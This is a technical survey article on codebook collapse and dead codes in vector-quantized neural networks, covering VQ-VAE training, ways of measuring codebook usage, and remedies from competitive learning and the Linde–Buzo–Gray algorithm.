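# Codebook collapse and dead codes in vector-quantized neural networks

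## What a codebook is and how a code goes unused

Vector quantization is a lossy compression method that replaces a vector (a list of numbers) with the nearest entry in a finite list of vectors, called the codebook. Each entry is a code. Anyone with the same codebook can recover an approximation of the original vector from just the entry's index, a single whole number. Engineers used the method to compress speech in the 1980s, and several early digital video formats relied on it. Since 2017 it has also been used as a layer in neural networks, which learn the codebook during training along with their other weights.

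After training, networks with such a layer often leave a large part of the codebook unused, which means they do not pick those entries for any input. Researchers call an unused entry a dead code and the general condition codebook collapse.

Learned codebooks are mainly used to make tokens, the discrete symbols that a language model reads and writes. Text already comes in discrete pieces, but images and sound do not. The survey *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) treats vector quantization as a key technique for bringing images, audio and video into language models, and *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers the same step for speech. *Transporting Quantiles to Codebook* (Zeng and Shi, 2026) adds proteins and new materials to the list. Since 2023, researchers have also built codebooks into the layers of language models, hoping to read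 a model's internal state from the codes it picks.

### Nearest-neighbour lookup

Suppose the codebook holds $K$ codes, $e_1, \dots, e_K$, each a vector of $D$ numbers. Given a vector $z$ of the same length, the quantizer measures the straight-line distance from $z$ to every code, picks the code at the smallest distance and passes that code on in place of $z$:

$$k = \arg\min_j \|z - e_j\|_2, \qquad z_q = e_k.$$

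The rule divides the space into regions, one per code. *Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) defines the region of code $k$ as the set of all points at least as close to $e_k$ as to any other code. This is the code's cell, or Voronoi cell, and the border between two neighbouring cells lies midway between their codes. Every code has a cell, even if no data ever falls in it. A cell can shrink without its code moving if another code moves closer.

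### The VQ-VAE and its three losses

*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the vector-quantised variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE, from which most later work descends. An encoder turns the input $x$ into one or more vectors, called encoder outputs and written $z_e$. The quantizer replaces each of them with its nearest code, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from the codes alone.

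For photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, their encoder produced a 32 by 32 grid of vectors, and all 1,024 positions shared a single codebook of 512 codes. Picking one of 512 codes takes 9 bits, so each photograph needed 9,216 bits, compared with 393,216 for the raw pixels. The rebuilt pictures looked only slightly blurrier than the originals. To generate new pictures, the researchers trained a second network to predict grids of indices, which the decoder turned into pixels.

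Training minimises a sum of three losses:

$$L = -\log p(x \mid z_q) + \|\mathrm{sg}[z_e] - e\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|z_e - \mathrm{sg}[e]\|_2^2.$$

Here $e$ is the chosen code, and $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop-gradient", marks a quantity that training treats as a constant. (The 2017 paper prints the first term without its minus sign; Dieleman, van den Oord and Simonyan (2018), in *The challenge of realistic music generation*, write it as above.)

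The first term, the reconstruction loss, grows when the decoder's copy is poor, and it trains both the encoder and the decoder. The second, the codebook loss, holds the encoder output fixed and pulls the chosen code towards it. The third, the commitment loss, holds the code fixed and pulls the encoder output towards it. Without the commitment loss, the encoder outputs could grow without limit whenever the codes learned more slowly than the encoder, since nothing else fixes the scale of the space. The weight on the commitment loss, $\beta$, was 0.25 in the 2017 experiments, and values from 0.1 to 2.0 gave similar results.

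Neural networks learn by passing a gradient, a signal of how each quantity should change to reduce the loss, backwards from the output to the input. A small change to an encoder output usually doesn't change which code is chosen, so the true gradient through the lookup is zero almost everywhere. The VQ-VAE therefore uses the straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient at the decoder's input to the encoder's output, as if no replacement had happened. Programmers write it as $z_e + \mathrm{sg}[z_q - z_e]$, whose value is the code but whose gradient goes to the encoder output. The copied gradient is a fair approximation when the code is close to the encoder output and a worse one as the distance grows.

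This matters for dead codes because the gradient of the reconstruction loss bypasses the codebook, so only the codebook loss updates the codes.

Many networks replace even that loss with a running average. If the assignments of encoder outputs to codes stay fixed, the position that minimises the codebook loss for a code is the mean of the encoder outputs assigned to it. Training sees the data in small batches, though, and the mean of one batch is noisy. So van den Oord and colleagues gave, in an appendix, an update by exponential moving average, usually shortened to EMA:

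$$N_i \leftarrow \gamma N_i + (1-\gamma)\,n_i, \qquad m_i \leftarrow \gamma m_i + (1-\gamma)\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} z_{i,j}, \qquad e_i \leftarrow \frac{m_i}{N_i}.$$

In this formula, $n_i$ is the number of encoder outputs in the batch assigned to code $i$, the $z_{i,j}$ are those outputs, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1, such as 0.99. $N_i$ is a running count of the outputs assigned to the code and $m_i$ is their running sum, both giving less weight to older batches. The 2017 experiments did not use this update, but Dieleman and colleagues adopted it a year later because it tended to speed up training. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2023) show in *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* that the simplest form of the update is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent on the codebook loss, with the averaging constant acting as the learning rate.

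### Only the chosen code moves

For plain gradient descent, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *NSVQ*, write the change to code $j$ after one batch as

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + \eta \sum_{i:\,q_i = j} (z_i - e_j),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $q_i$ is the index of the code nearest to encoder output $z_i$. The sum runs only over the encoder outputs that fell to code $j$. If none did, the sum is empty and the code stays exactly where it was.

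The EMA update also leaves an unused code in place, because a batch with no assignments shrinks both $N_i$ and $m_i$ by the factor $\gamma$ and so preserves their ratio, which is the code. But after a thousand such batches at $\gamma = 0.99$, the old count and sum have fallen to about 0.004% of their former size, so if an encoder output then lands in the cell, the code jumps almost all the way to it.

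For example, suppose a two-dimensional codebook has three codes, A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (2, 4), and the encoder produces five outputs. All three codes are in use, since the outputs at (1, 1) and (1, −1) are nearest to A, those at (3, 1) and (3, −1) are nearest to B, and the one at (1, 3) is nearest to C. If each code moves halfway to the mean of the outputs nearest to it, A moves to (0.5, 0), B to (3.5, 0) and C to (1.5, 3.5).

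But the same training step has also changed the encoder's weights. Suppose the outputs for the same five inputs now land two squares lower. The fifth output is at (1, 1), about 1.1 squares from A and 2.5 from C, so it is assigned to A. C has no points left and stays at (1.5, 3.5). A and B keep moving, A towards (1, −1), the mean of its three points, and B towards (3, −2). Even if the encoder never changes again, C stays unused, because the fifth output is 2 squares from A's final position and still 2.5 from C. C's cell covers the whole upper part of the sheet, but no outputs land there.

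Using C could reduce the quantization error. With only A and B in use, the squared distances from the five points to their codes add up to 10. If C were at (1, 1), A could move to (1, −2) and the total would be 4. No term in the training objective pushes C there. The commitment loss makes this slightly worse by pulling the fifth output towards A and, in this drawing, away from C.

Huh and colleagues conclude that a code the quantizer has stopped choosing will probably stay unchosen. It can still return to use if encoder outputs move back into its empty cell, or if the cell expands to cover them when neighbouring codes move away. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, *Collapse-Free Prototype Readout Layer for Transformer Encoders* (2026) reports that a standard VQ-VAE used 12 of its 64 codes (18.8%) after the first pass through the data and all 64 after 44 passes. With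 16 codes, the same kind of network used 81.2% after the first pass and all 16 after six.

The recovery is real but may be smaller than it looks, because the experiment counted a code as used only if it received more than 1% of the assignments. Some of the 52 "unused" codes may already have been receiving a few encoder outputs and small updates. The codebooks also had only 16 or 64 codes, while image and speech systems use thousands.

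### Dead codes, collapse and lost capacity

A dead code is a code that the quantizer never chooses over a stated sample or stretch of training. The definition has to include the sample because a code chosen for one encoder output in a million will almost certainly look dead in a test on ten thousand.

Codebook collapse is the state in which a large share of the codes are dead or almost never chosen, though definitions vary. Dieleman and colleagues used the term in 2018 to mean that some portion of the codebook falls out of use during training, and they called the cause unclear. *Jukebox* (2020), which describes a system for generating music, uses it for the extreme case where every encoder output goes to one code or a handful. Some papers call it "index collapse" instead. "Posterior collapse" is a different problem, found in older autoencoders, in which the decoder is powerful enough to ignore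 the encoder. The 2017 authors designed the VQ-VAE to avoid posterior collapse, and it largely does.

Dead codes reduce the maximum number of bits each token can carry. A choice among $K$ codes can carry at most $\log_2 K$ bits, so in *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*, Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026) take $T \log_2 K$ as the nominal budget for an input that becomes $T$ tokens. If the quantizer only ever chooses $M$ of the codes, the ceiling drops to $\log_2 M$ bits per token. The dead codes still take up memory, and a full search still measures the distance to every one of them.

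Because the number of bits a token can carry is the logarithm of the number of codes in use, losing a moderate share of the codes lowers the bitrate only slightly. WavTokenizer, a speech codec in the review by Guo and colleagues, has one codebook of 4,096 codes and emits 75 tokens a second, so it can carry 12 bits per token, or 900 bits a second. If half of its codes died, each token would lose one bit and the ceiling would fall to 825 bits a second. If 97% died, each token would lose about five bits and the ceiling would fall to about 520. Many other codecs chain several codebooks of 1,024 codes, each of which encodes the error left by the one before it, and the same arithmetic applies to each codebook separately.

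Losses on that scale occur in VQGAN, a widely used image tokenizer from 2021 that adds to the VQ-VAE a second network that learns to tell rebuilt pictures from real ones. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reprints VQGAN's usage, the share of codes chosen at least once, on the ImageNet photographs for three codebook sizes. The last three columns are calculated from the first two.

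| Codes in the codebook | Usage | Codes in use, roughly | Ceiling from the full codebook | Ceiling from the codes in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.4% | 560 | 14.0 bits | 9.1 bits |
| 50,000 | 1.1% | 550 | 15.6 bits | 9.1 bits |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 | 16.6 bits | 9.0 bits |

The number of codes in use hardly depends on the codebook's size. Adding more than 80,000 codes gave no benefit, and the network had about the capacity of the 512-code VQ-VAE of 2017. Its rFID, which measures how far rebuilt images differ statistically from the originals (lower is better), fell from 5.96 to 5.44 between the first and second codebook sizes and then stayed there.

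A larger codebook can even leave fewer codes in use. Zeng and Shi trained a VQGAN-style network on CIFAR-10 with 1,024 codes and again with 10,240, keeping the encoder, decoder and code vector length the same. The number of active codes fell from 467 to 280, and rFID worsened from 2.40 to 2.65. They also measured the entropy of the codes, which is the average information a token carries given how often each code is used, and from which perplexity is calculated. It was 8.81 bits for the smaller codebook and 8.07 for the larger. The maximum possible entropies for 467 and 280 codes are 8.87 and 8.13 bits, so the active codes were used almost equally often, and nearly all of the missing capacity was in the dead codes. The even use may be partly due to an extra loss in that training run that rewards it.

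## Measuring how much of a codebook is used

Most measures of codebook use start from a tally. Researchers run the quantizer over a sample of $N$ encoder outputs and count how often it picks each of the $K$ codes. If code $j$ comes up $c_j$ times, its frequency is $p_j = c_j / N$, and

$$\text{usage} = \frac{|\{j : c_j > 0\}|}{K}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j:\,p_j > 0} p_j \log_2 p_j, \qquad \text{perplexity} = 2^H.$$

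The entropy $H$ is in bits per token, and perplexity, $2^H$, is the number of equally frequent codes that would have the same entropy. Some papers, such as *Protein Structure Tokenization via Geometric Byte Pair Encoding* (2025), use natural logarithms and write perplexity as $\exp(H)$, which gives the same number.

If four codes in a codebook of eight have frequencies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 and the other four are never used, usage is 50%. The entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits, and the perplexity is $2^{1.75}$, or about 3.36. The perplexity is below 4, the number of codes in use, because those codes are not used equally often.

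A perplexity of 3.36 would be reasonable for eight codes but very low for a thousand, so papers often divide by the maximum, in one of two ways. The protein paper divides perplexity by $K$, which gives 42% in the example. *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) divides the entropy by $\log_2 K$, which gives 58%, and calls the result "entropy efficiency". The gap between the two measures widens as codebooks grow. Suppose that VQGAN used about 560 of its 16,384 codes, all equally often. Perplexity divided by $K$ would be 3.4%, but entropy efficiency would be 9.1 bits out of 14, or 65%. The audio paper treats values close to 0 as the sign of collapse, but a codebook with 97% of its codes dead can score far above 0.

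Usage and perplexity also measure different things, so *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports both. In its example, all ten codes in a codebook are in use, so usage is 100%. Perplexity is 10.00 if the codes are equally frequent, but 1.02 if nearly all vectors are assigned to one code.

In their experiments, usage and perplexity sometimes rank methods in opposite orders. With 16,384 two-dimensional codes trained on CIFAR-10, the EMA update reached 97.6% usage and a perplexity of 14,460. Their own method, which adds a loss that matches the spread of the codes to the spread of the encoder outputs, reached 99.3% usage and a perplexity of 12,279. It left about 280 fewer codes idle but used the others less evenly. The reconstruction loss was the same.

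Low perplexity can also come from the data. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) examines a model that represents telescope images as tokens from a codebook of 4,375 codes. On images from one sky survey, the tokenizer used 312 codes with a perplexity of 2.5, because most of each image is empty sky and one "empty" code accounts for most of the tokens. For a second survey, the paper separates patches that overlap a galaxy or star from patches of bare sky. The sky patches used more codes (356 against 237) but had a much lower perplexity (5.2 against 28.2). Even 28.2 is far below 4,375, so empty sky explains only part of the gap.

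### A code missing from the sample

A very rare code hardly changes the perplexity, but it counts towards usage in full as soon as the sample catches it once. If tokens were independent draws, a code with frequency $p$ would be absent from $N$ of them with probability

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

If the quantizer picks a code once per million tokens on average, a test on 1.31 million tokens (5,120 images at 256 tokens each) has a chance of $e^{-1.31}$, about 27%, of missing the code and making it look dead. With the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which give 12.8 million tokens, that chance falls to about three in a million.

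Real tokens are not independent, though. Neighbouring patches of a photograph resemble each other, so a rare code may appear fifty times in one picture and not at all in the next ten thousand. A sample of a million tokens therefore gives fewer independent chances to observe a rare code than its size suggests, and the risk of wrongly declaring a code dead is higher than the formula gives.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the likely frequency of an unseen code. A code with frequency $3/N$ has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in $N$ draws. The tokenizer in *ENSEMBITS* (2026), which turns the shapes that proteins move between into tokens, used 2,045 of its 2,048 codes in about 7.3 million assignments. Each of the other three codes would very probably have appeared if its frequency were above one in 2.4 million. The average code has a frequency of one in 2,048, so those three are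 probably at least about a thousand times rarer than average, and it is reasonable to call them dead.

A small sample can instead understate usage, because $N$ tokens cannot contain more than $N$ different codes. Fang and colleagues trained on ImageNet in batches of 32 images with 256 tokens each, or 8,192 tokens per batch. One batch can therefore contain at most 8.2% of a codebook of 100,000 codes, even if every code is in use. They report 100% usage at that size, so they must have counted over many batches.

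A sample several times larger than the codebook still falls short, since random draws repeat themselves. If all $K$ codes were equally frequent, $N$ independent tokens would on average show a share of

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^N \approx 1 - e^{-N/K}$$

of them. That is 63% when there is one token per code, 86.5% with two and 98.2% with four. Uneven frequencies only lower these figures.

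Usage also depends on which data the sample contains. With 16,384 codes and the distribution-matching loss, Fang and colleagues measured 100% usage on CIFAR-10 and 87.5% on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. With the EMA update, usage was 80.8% on CIFAR-10 and 22.2% on SVHN. They trained a separate network on each dataset and suggest that the house numbers may not be varied enough to need every code. *Phaedra* (2026), on tokens for physics simulations, reports usage over the whole test set separately for each dataset, so readers can see such differences.

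Measured usage also depends on when codes are counted. *FOUNDv2* (2025), which describes a tokenizer for records of user behaviour, defines usage as the percentage of unique codes used during training. Read literally, this includes a code that the quantizer picked in the first hour and never again. In *Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a related difference between training and later use in DALL-E, OpenAI's 2021 image generator. Its tokenizer picks codes partly at random during training, which activates most of them, but afterwards it uses only a small subset.

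Some researchers estimate usage from the codes themselves instead of a tally, for instance by treating a code as live if its vector in the model's embedding table is long enough. The astronomy paper tried this on the survey where the tokenizer chose 312 codes, or 7.1% of the codebook, and got 9.6%. It attributes the difference to rarely chosen codes, which still receive some gradient and so keep their length.

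### The Lorenz curve

In *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026) show code usage as a Lorenz curve, which economists use for income inequality. They sort the codes from least to most often chosen and plot the cumulative share of assignments against the cumulative share of codes. If the quantizer chooses all codes equally often, the curve is a straight diagonal. The more a few codes dominate, the further the curve falls below the diagonal.

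Dead codes add nothing to the running total, so the curve starts with a flat stretch whose length is one minus the usage. Rare codes add a little, so the curve then rises slowly. In the eight-code example, the curve stays at zero for the first half of the codebook, then rises to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1.

If each of the four dead codes instead had a frequency of one in a thousand, and the other four shrank in proportion, usage would double from 50% to 100%, but perplexity would rise only from 3.36 to 3.45. The codebook would seem to have recovered if we looked only at usage, and to have barely changed if we looked only at perplexity. The Lorenz curve shows both that every code is now used, because it rises from the very start, and that half of them are rarely used, because it reaches only 0.4% by the halfway point.

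On a printed plot, 0.4% is hard to tell from zero. *Elucidating the design space of language models for image generation* (2024) avoids this problem by sorting the codes and plotting the logarithm of each code's count over the ImageNet training set. Its plot for VQGAN shows that only about 1,000 of 16,384 codes are used, and many of those are extremely rare. The paper also plots a tokenizer with a fixed grid of 65,536 codes, which uses all of them and has no such tail of rare codes.

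The flat stretch is also only as reliable as the sample used to measure it. Reyhanian and Wiskott drew their curves, which compare networks trained with and without restarts, from the ImageNet validation set. At 4,096 tokens per image for the single-codebook network, the full set gives about 205 million tokens, and a code absent from all of them is effectively dead. Waiting for that many tokens is impractical during training, so their restart rule overwrites any code with fewer than two assignments in the last ten batches. This rule does not distinguish dead codes from rare ones, which matters most where code frequencies fall off steeply, as they do in codebooks built into language models.

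The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal. It is 0 when all codes are equally frequent and close to 1 when a few codes account for all uses. *Decoupled Residual Quantization for Robust Semantic IDs in Recommendation* (2026) reports it for codebooks of 4,096 codes that label items in a recommender system. One codebook had 512 active codes and a Gini coefficient of 0.899, and another had all 4,096 active and a coefficient of 0.225. If the 512 active codes had been equally frequent, the coefficient would have been 0.875, the share of dead codes, so dead codes account for almost all of the inequality in that codebook. This can't be seen from the coefficient without the count of active codes, because the coefficient can barely change when dead codes become rare ones. In the eight-code example, it falls only from 0.66 to 0.65.

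### Per batch, running window or whole validation set

Image tokenizer papers measure "usage" over at least three different samples. *Vector-Quantized Image Modeling with Improved VQGAN* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2021) counted the codes used in a batch of 256 test images and averaged over the test set. *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the LlamaGen image generator, counted the codes present in a queue of the latest 65,536 tokens. *Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues, 2023), which compared a learned codebook with a fixed grid, counted every code used at least once while encoding the 50,000 validation images.

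The table's last column comes from the formula for equally frequent codes. The other token counts come from the numbers of images and tokens per image in the papers.

| Source | Sample | Tokens in the sample | Codes | Reported usage | Usage if all codes were equally frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | one batch, averaged | 262,144 | 8,192 | 96% | 100% |
| Sun and colleagues | running window | 65,536 | 4,096 | 100% | 100% |
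| Same | same | 65,536 | 8,192 | 75% | 99.97% |
| Same | same | 65,536 | 16,384 | 97% | 98.2% |
| Same | same | 65,536 | 32,768 | 85% | 86.5% |
| Mentzer and colleagues, learned codebook | validation set | 12.8 million | 1,024 | 81% | 100% |
| Same, fixed grid | validation set | 12.8 million | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

The fall from 97% to 85% in the LlamaGen rows is almost exactly what the window would show if every code were used equally often, so it is not evidence of dead codes. The 75% usage at 8,192 codes is a real shortfall. About 2,000 codes were missing from a window that should have included nearly all of them, though the window alone cannot show whether they were dead or just rare.

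The two 100% figures differ in meaning. A code that the quantizer picks once in a million tokens would appear in the LlamaGen window only about 6% of the time, so a codebook with many such codes could not have scored 100% there. The same code would almost certainly appear in the validation set and count as used, even though an average code in the fixed grid appears there 12,800 times. The 100% for LlamaGen is therefore stronger evidence of reasonably even use. A code missing from the validation set is more likely to be dead than one missing from the LlamaGen window, so the 81% measured on the validation set is good evidence that about 195 of the 1,024 learned codes were dead or close to it.

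Averaging over batches makes the figure more ambiguous. The 96% that Yu and colleagues report could mean that the same 4% of codes were missing from every batch, or that a larger group were each missing from some batches. A paper may also report an average without saying so. The protein paper defines usage over a whole corpus, but it lists 99.00% for FoldSeek, which has an alphabet of 20 codes. A single count of 20 codes can't give a value between 95% and 100%, so that figure must be an average of several counts.

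Comparison tables often put all of these in one column. *Scalable Training for Vector-Quantized Networks with 100% Codebook Utilization* (Chang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists 97% for LlamaGen and 100% for its own method, both with 16,384 codes. A window of 65,536 tokens would miss about 300 of those codes on average even if all were equally frequent, so the 100% almost certainly rests on a larger sample, and the three-point difference is weak evidence about the codebooks. The paper also reports 100% for a codebook of about 262,000 codes. Observing every code takes at least that many tokens, and would take about 3.4 million on average if all were equally frequent.

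The differences are small compared with a real collapse. The same table lists VQGAN's usage as 5.9% at 16,384 codes, while *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* reprints a figure of 3.4%. The sample or the training run could explain the gap, but by either figure more than 90% of the codes went unused.

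## Dead units before deep learning: competitive learning and quantizer design, 1976–1997

Researchers knew about unused codes decades before VQGAN. The problem appeared in competitive learning, a neural network method that grew out of models of the visual cortex, including Christoph von der Malsburg's (1973) and Stephen Grossberg's (1976). The simplest competitive network is a single layer of units, each with a vector of weights, and has no encoder or decoder. The unit whose weights are closest to an input wins, and training moves its weights towards that input. Each unit is a code and the layer is a codebook, so a "dead unit" in this literature is a dead code.

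The lecture slides *Competitive Networks* call this update the Kohonen rule, after Teuvo Kohonen. Gradient descent on the VQ-VAE's codebook loss takes the same step when the batch holds one vector, and the losing codes also stay where they are. In a competitive network, however, the input $x$ is raw data, such as a block of pixels, and stays fixed throughout training, whereas a VQ-VAE's encoder outputs drift. Units in a competitive network therefore usually die because they start in a bad position.

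Suppose all inputs lie between 0 and 1, and three codes start at 0.4, 0.6 and 5. Every input is less than 1 away from the first two codes and at least 4 away from the third, so the third doesn't win and doesn't move. The first two only move towards inputs, so they stay between 0 and 1 and the third never wins. Bezdek, Pal and Tsao, in *Two Generalizations of Kohonen Clustering*, single out starting points outside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains it, as a source of trouble. A simple precaution is to start each code on a different training vector, which researchers took up again for neural codebooks from 2020.

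### Moving the losing codes

David Rumelhart and David Zipser ran into dead units in 1985 while training small networks on pictures of letters. The letters covered only part of the grid, so a unit could start with most of its weight on squares that were always blank and never win. Their first remedy, leaky learning, also moves the losing units towards each input, at a rate they set ten times lower than the winner's. A unit that never wins then drifts towards the data until it starts to win.

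DeSieno, in *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning* (1988), objects that leaky learning pulls the final codes towards the average of all the inputs. A short calculation shows how much this depends on the size of the codebook. If $K$ codes win equally often and the losers' rate stays at a tenth of the winner's, the pulls on code $j$ balance at

$$e_j = \frac{m_j + 0.1\,(K-1)\,r_j}{1 + 0.1\,(K-1)},$$

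where $m_j$ is the mean of the inputs that code $j$ wins and $r_j$ is the mean of all the others. With two codes, a code's own inputs have 91% of the weight. With 15 codes they have 42%, and with 1,024 about 1%, so the codes would all end up almost on top of one another. Rumelhart and Zipser's letter experiments had two or four competing units, which is why the leak did them little harm. A larger codebook needs a much smaller leak, or one that fades out.

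Robert Hecht-Nielsen's remedy of 1987 moves the data instead. Training starts with inputs that are mostly a fixed vector $u$, whose entries are all equal, with a little of the real data mixed in:

$$x' = \beta x + (1-\beta)\,u.$$

While $\beta$ is close to 0, all the blended inputs lie close to $u$, so codes that start there are close to every input. As $\beta$ rises to 1, the inputs spread out to their true positions and pull the codes with them. DeSieno objected that such methods tend to lengthen training, and plain competitive learning was already slow.

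Kohonen's networks arrange the codes on a grid and update the winner's grid neighbours along with the winner. In the 5 by 5 example grid in *Competitive Networks*, a win by the central code moves 5 codes at radius 1 and 13 at radius 2. A code far from the data therefore moves whenever one of its grid neighbours wins. The neighbourhood shrinks during training, which reduces both the pull on losing codes and the resulting distortion. Kohonen used neighbourhoods mainly to make nearby codes on the grid represent similar inputs, and having fewer dead codes was a side benefit. Once the radius reaches zero, only the winner moves, so any code still too far from the data to win stays dead.

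### DeSieno's conscience

Rumelhart and Zipser also tried a second remedy, which leaves the losing codes where they are and changes who wins. They gave each unit a threshold that rises when it wins and falls when it loses. DeSieno developed this idea into an algorithm that runs two contests for every input. The first is the ordinary one: $y_i$ is 1 for the code nearest to $x$ and 0 for the rest. Its result updates a running estimate of how often each code wins,

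$$p_i \leftarrow p_i + B\,(y_i - p_i),$$

where $B$ is a small constant. The estimate then sets a bias,

$$b_i = C\left(\tfrac{1}{K} - p_i\right),$$

which is positive for a code that wins less than its fair share of $1/K$ and negative for one that wins more. The second contest picks the code with the smallest value of $\|e_i - x\|^2 - b_i$, and only that code moves towards $x$. The name comes from DeSieno's image of a unit that wins too often and "begins to feel guilty". With $C = 0$ the algorithm reduces to plain competitive learning.

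DeSieno set $B$ to 0.0001 and $C$ to 10, so each win adds about 0.001 to a code's effective squared distance. If 15 codes spread evenly over an interval of length 1, the squared distance between neighbours is about 0.004, so a surplus of four or five wins is enough to shift some inputs to a neighbouring code. A code that has never won ($p_i = 0$) has its squared distance reduced by 10/15, or about 0.67, which lets it win inputs up to 0.8 away even when another code matches them exactly. The estimate $p_i$ comes from the first contest, which has no bias. The finished quantizer also uses plain nearest-neighbour lookup, so training evens out the frequencies that will apply in use.

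The simulations used 15 codes on a one-dimensional problem. Each input was the product of two random numbers between 0 and 1, so half of all inputs fell below 0.19. All the codes started at 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.03, plain learning had not spread the codes in proportion to the data after 32,000 inputs, while the conscience gave each code a roughly equal share of the inputs after 3,200. At rates of 0.10 and 0.01, several codes under plain learning had not won once by the end of the runs, which lasted 3,200 and 9,600 inputs respectively.

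DeSieno then removed all inputs between 0.2 and 0.4. Under plain learning, a single code crossed the gap and then won every input on the left side, because the codes to the right of the gap were farther away. If the remaining inputs kept their relative frequencies, that code won about 69% of them. With the conscience mechanism, the codes spread over both sides.

These tests are small, and DeSieno judged them from plots. Starting all 15 codes at one point is also about the worst start for plain learning. Starting them on sampled inputs would have placed about half of them below 0.19. The gap experiment is more informative, since real data often falls into separate clumps. Fritzke (1997), in *Other Methods*, writes that with the conscience all codes eventually win about equally often, which maximises the entropy of the codes, so perplexity approaches $K$.

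### Multiplying distance by the win count

The conscience has two constants to tune, and $C$ depends on the scale of the data. Stanley Ahalt and colleagues avoided both in 1990 with frequency-sensitive competitive learning. Choy and Siu, in *Distortion Sensitive Competitive Learning for Vector Quantizer Design*, give the rule in a form that makes it easy to compare with others. Every code has a count $u_i$, which starts at 1. For each input, the winner is

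$$k = \arg\min_i\; u_i\,\|x - e_i\|^2,$$

and training moves code $k$ towards $x$ and adds 1 to $u_k$.

A code that has never won keeps a count of 1. Once its rival has won 1,000 times, the rival's squared distance is multiplied by 1,001, so the idle code wins any input that is less than about 32 times as far from it as from the rival. The counts only grow, so a stranded code eventually wins an input, however far away it started. The rule tends to even out the counts but doesn't make them exactly equal, because two codes can stay in balance with unequal counts if the one with more wins lies closer to the inputs they compete for. Later researchers built the same pressure towards even use into the training loss of neural codebooks.

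The frequency-sensitive rule needs little computation because it moves only one code per input. Choy and Siu timed it against "neural gas", a 1993 algorithm that moves many codes at each step, by amounts that depend on how they rank in distance from the input. With 1,024 codes on one test photograph, the frequency-sensitive rule took 295 seconds and neural gas took 12,187. Roughly a factor of three of that difference comes from a search shortcut that Choy and Siu could apply only to the faster methods. Neural gas produced a codebook that was better by 1 decibel. Watkins and Tummala, in *Multiple Stage Vector Quantization Using Competitive Learning*, found that the frequency-sensitive rule needed far less computation than the standard engineering method for small codebooks but excessive training for large ones.

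### The Linde–Buzo–Gray algorithm and the empty cell

That standard method came from communications engineering. *An Algorithm for Vector Quantizer Design* (Linde, Buzo and Gray, 1980) extended an unpublished procedure that Stuart Lloyd had written down at Bell Laboratories in 1957. The algorithm, usually called LBG, alternates two steps over the whole training set. It assigns every training vector to its nearest code, then moves every code to the mean of the vectors assigned to it. Neither step can increase the average error, and on a finite training set the codebook stops changing after finitely many rounds. The final codebook may still be much worse than the best possible one.

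The second step breaks down when a cell contains no training vectors, because there is nothing to average. Linde and colleagues suggest dropping the code and continuing with one fewer, keeping its previous position, moving it into another cell, or starting again from a different initial codebook. In their main worked example they kept the old position, so a dead code stays dead, but they report that empty cells caused no trouble in their examples. Neural network researchers later adopted the third option, moving the code into another cell, as restarts.

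They also gave a way to build the initial codebook that makes empty cells unlikely. It starts with a single code at the mean of all the data and splits it into two, $y + \varepsilon$ and $y - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small fixed vector. LBG improves the pair, then each code splits again, and the codebook keeps doubling in size. Because $y$ is the mean of the vectors in its cell, each new code gets some of them unless they all lie on the plane that separates the two codes. This happens when a cell has only one training vector, in which case one code takes that vector and the other gets nothing.

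Even with splitting, LBG can settle on a poor codebook in which some codes barely reduce the error. In *The LBG-U Method for Vector Quantization* (1997), Fritzke runs LBG until it settles and scores each code by its utility, which is how much it reduces the error. He then moves the least useful code to a location where the error is large and runs LBG again.

Utility and win count can rank codes differently. If a code sits at the mean of its $n$ vectors and all of them would pass to one other code at distance $\delta$, removing it raises the total squared error by $n\delta^2$, which is its utility. A code with 100 vectors and a near-duplicate 0.5 away has a utility of 25, while a code with one vector and its nearest neighbor 10 away has a utility of 100. A rule based on counts would move the second code, and LBG-U would move the first. A dead code has zero utility, so LBG-U moves it before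 any code with positive utility.

LBG-U must stop because it continues only while each round strictly lowers the error. A finite training set can be divided among $K$ codes in only finitely many ways, and each division has a fixed lowest error, so no division can recur while the error keeps falling. This doesn't guarantee that the final codebook is the best possible. On artificial data, Fritzke reports clearly lower errors than LBG with only modestly more computation.

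### Equal use and least error

The two traditions defined an optimal codebook differently. For DeSieno, every code wins with probability $1/K$, while for Linde and colleagues, the average error is as low as possible. Both definitions rule out dead codes, because moving an unused code onto a poorly represented input makes usage more even and lowers the error. They differ on how evenly the live codes should be used.

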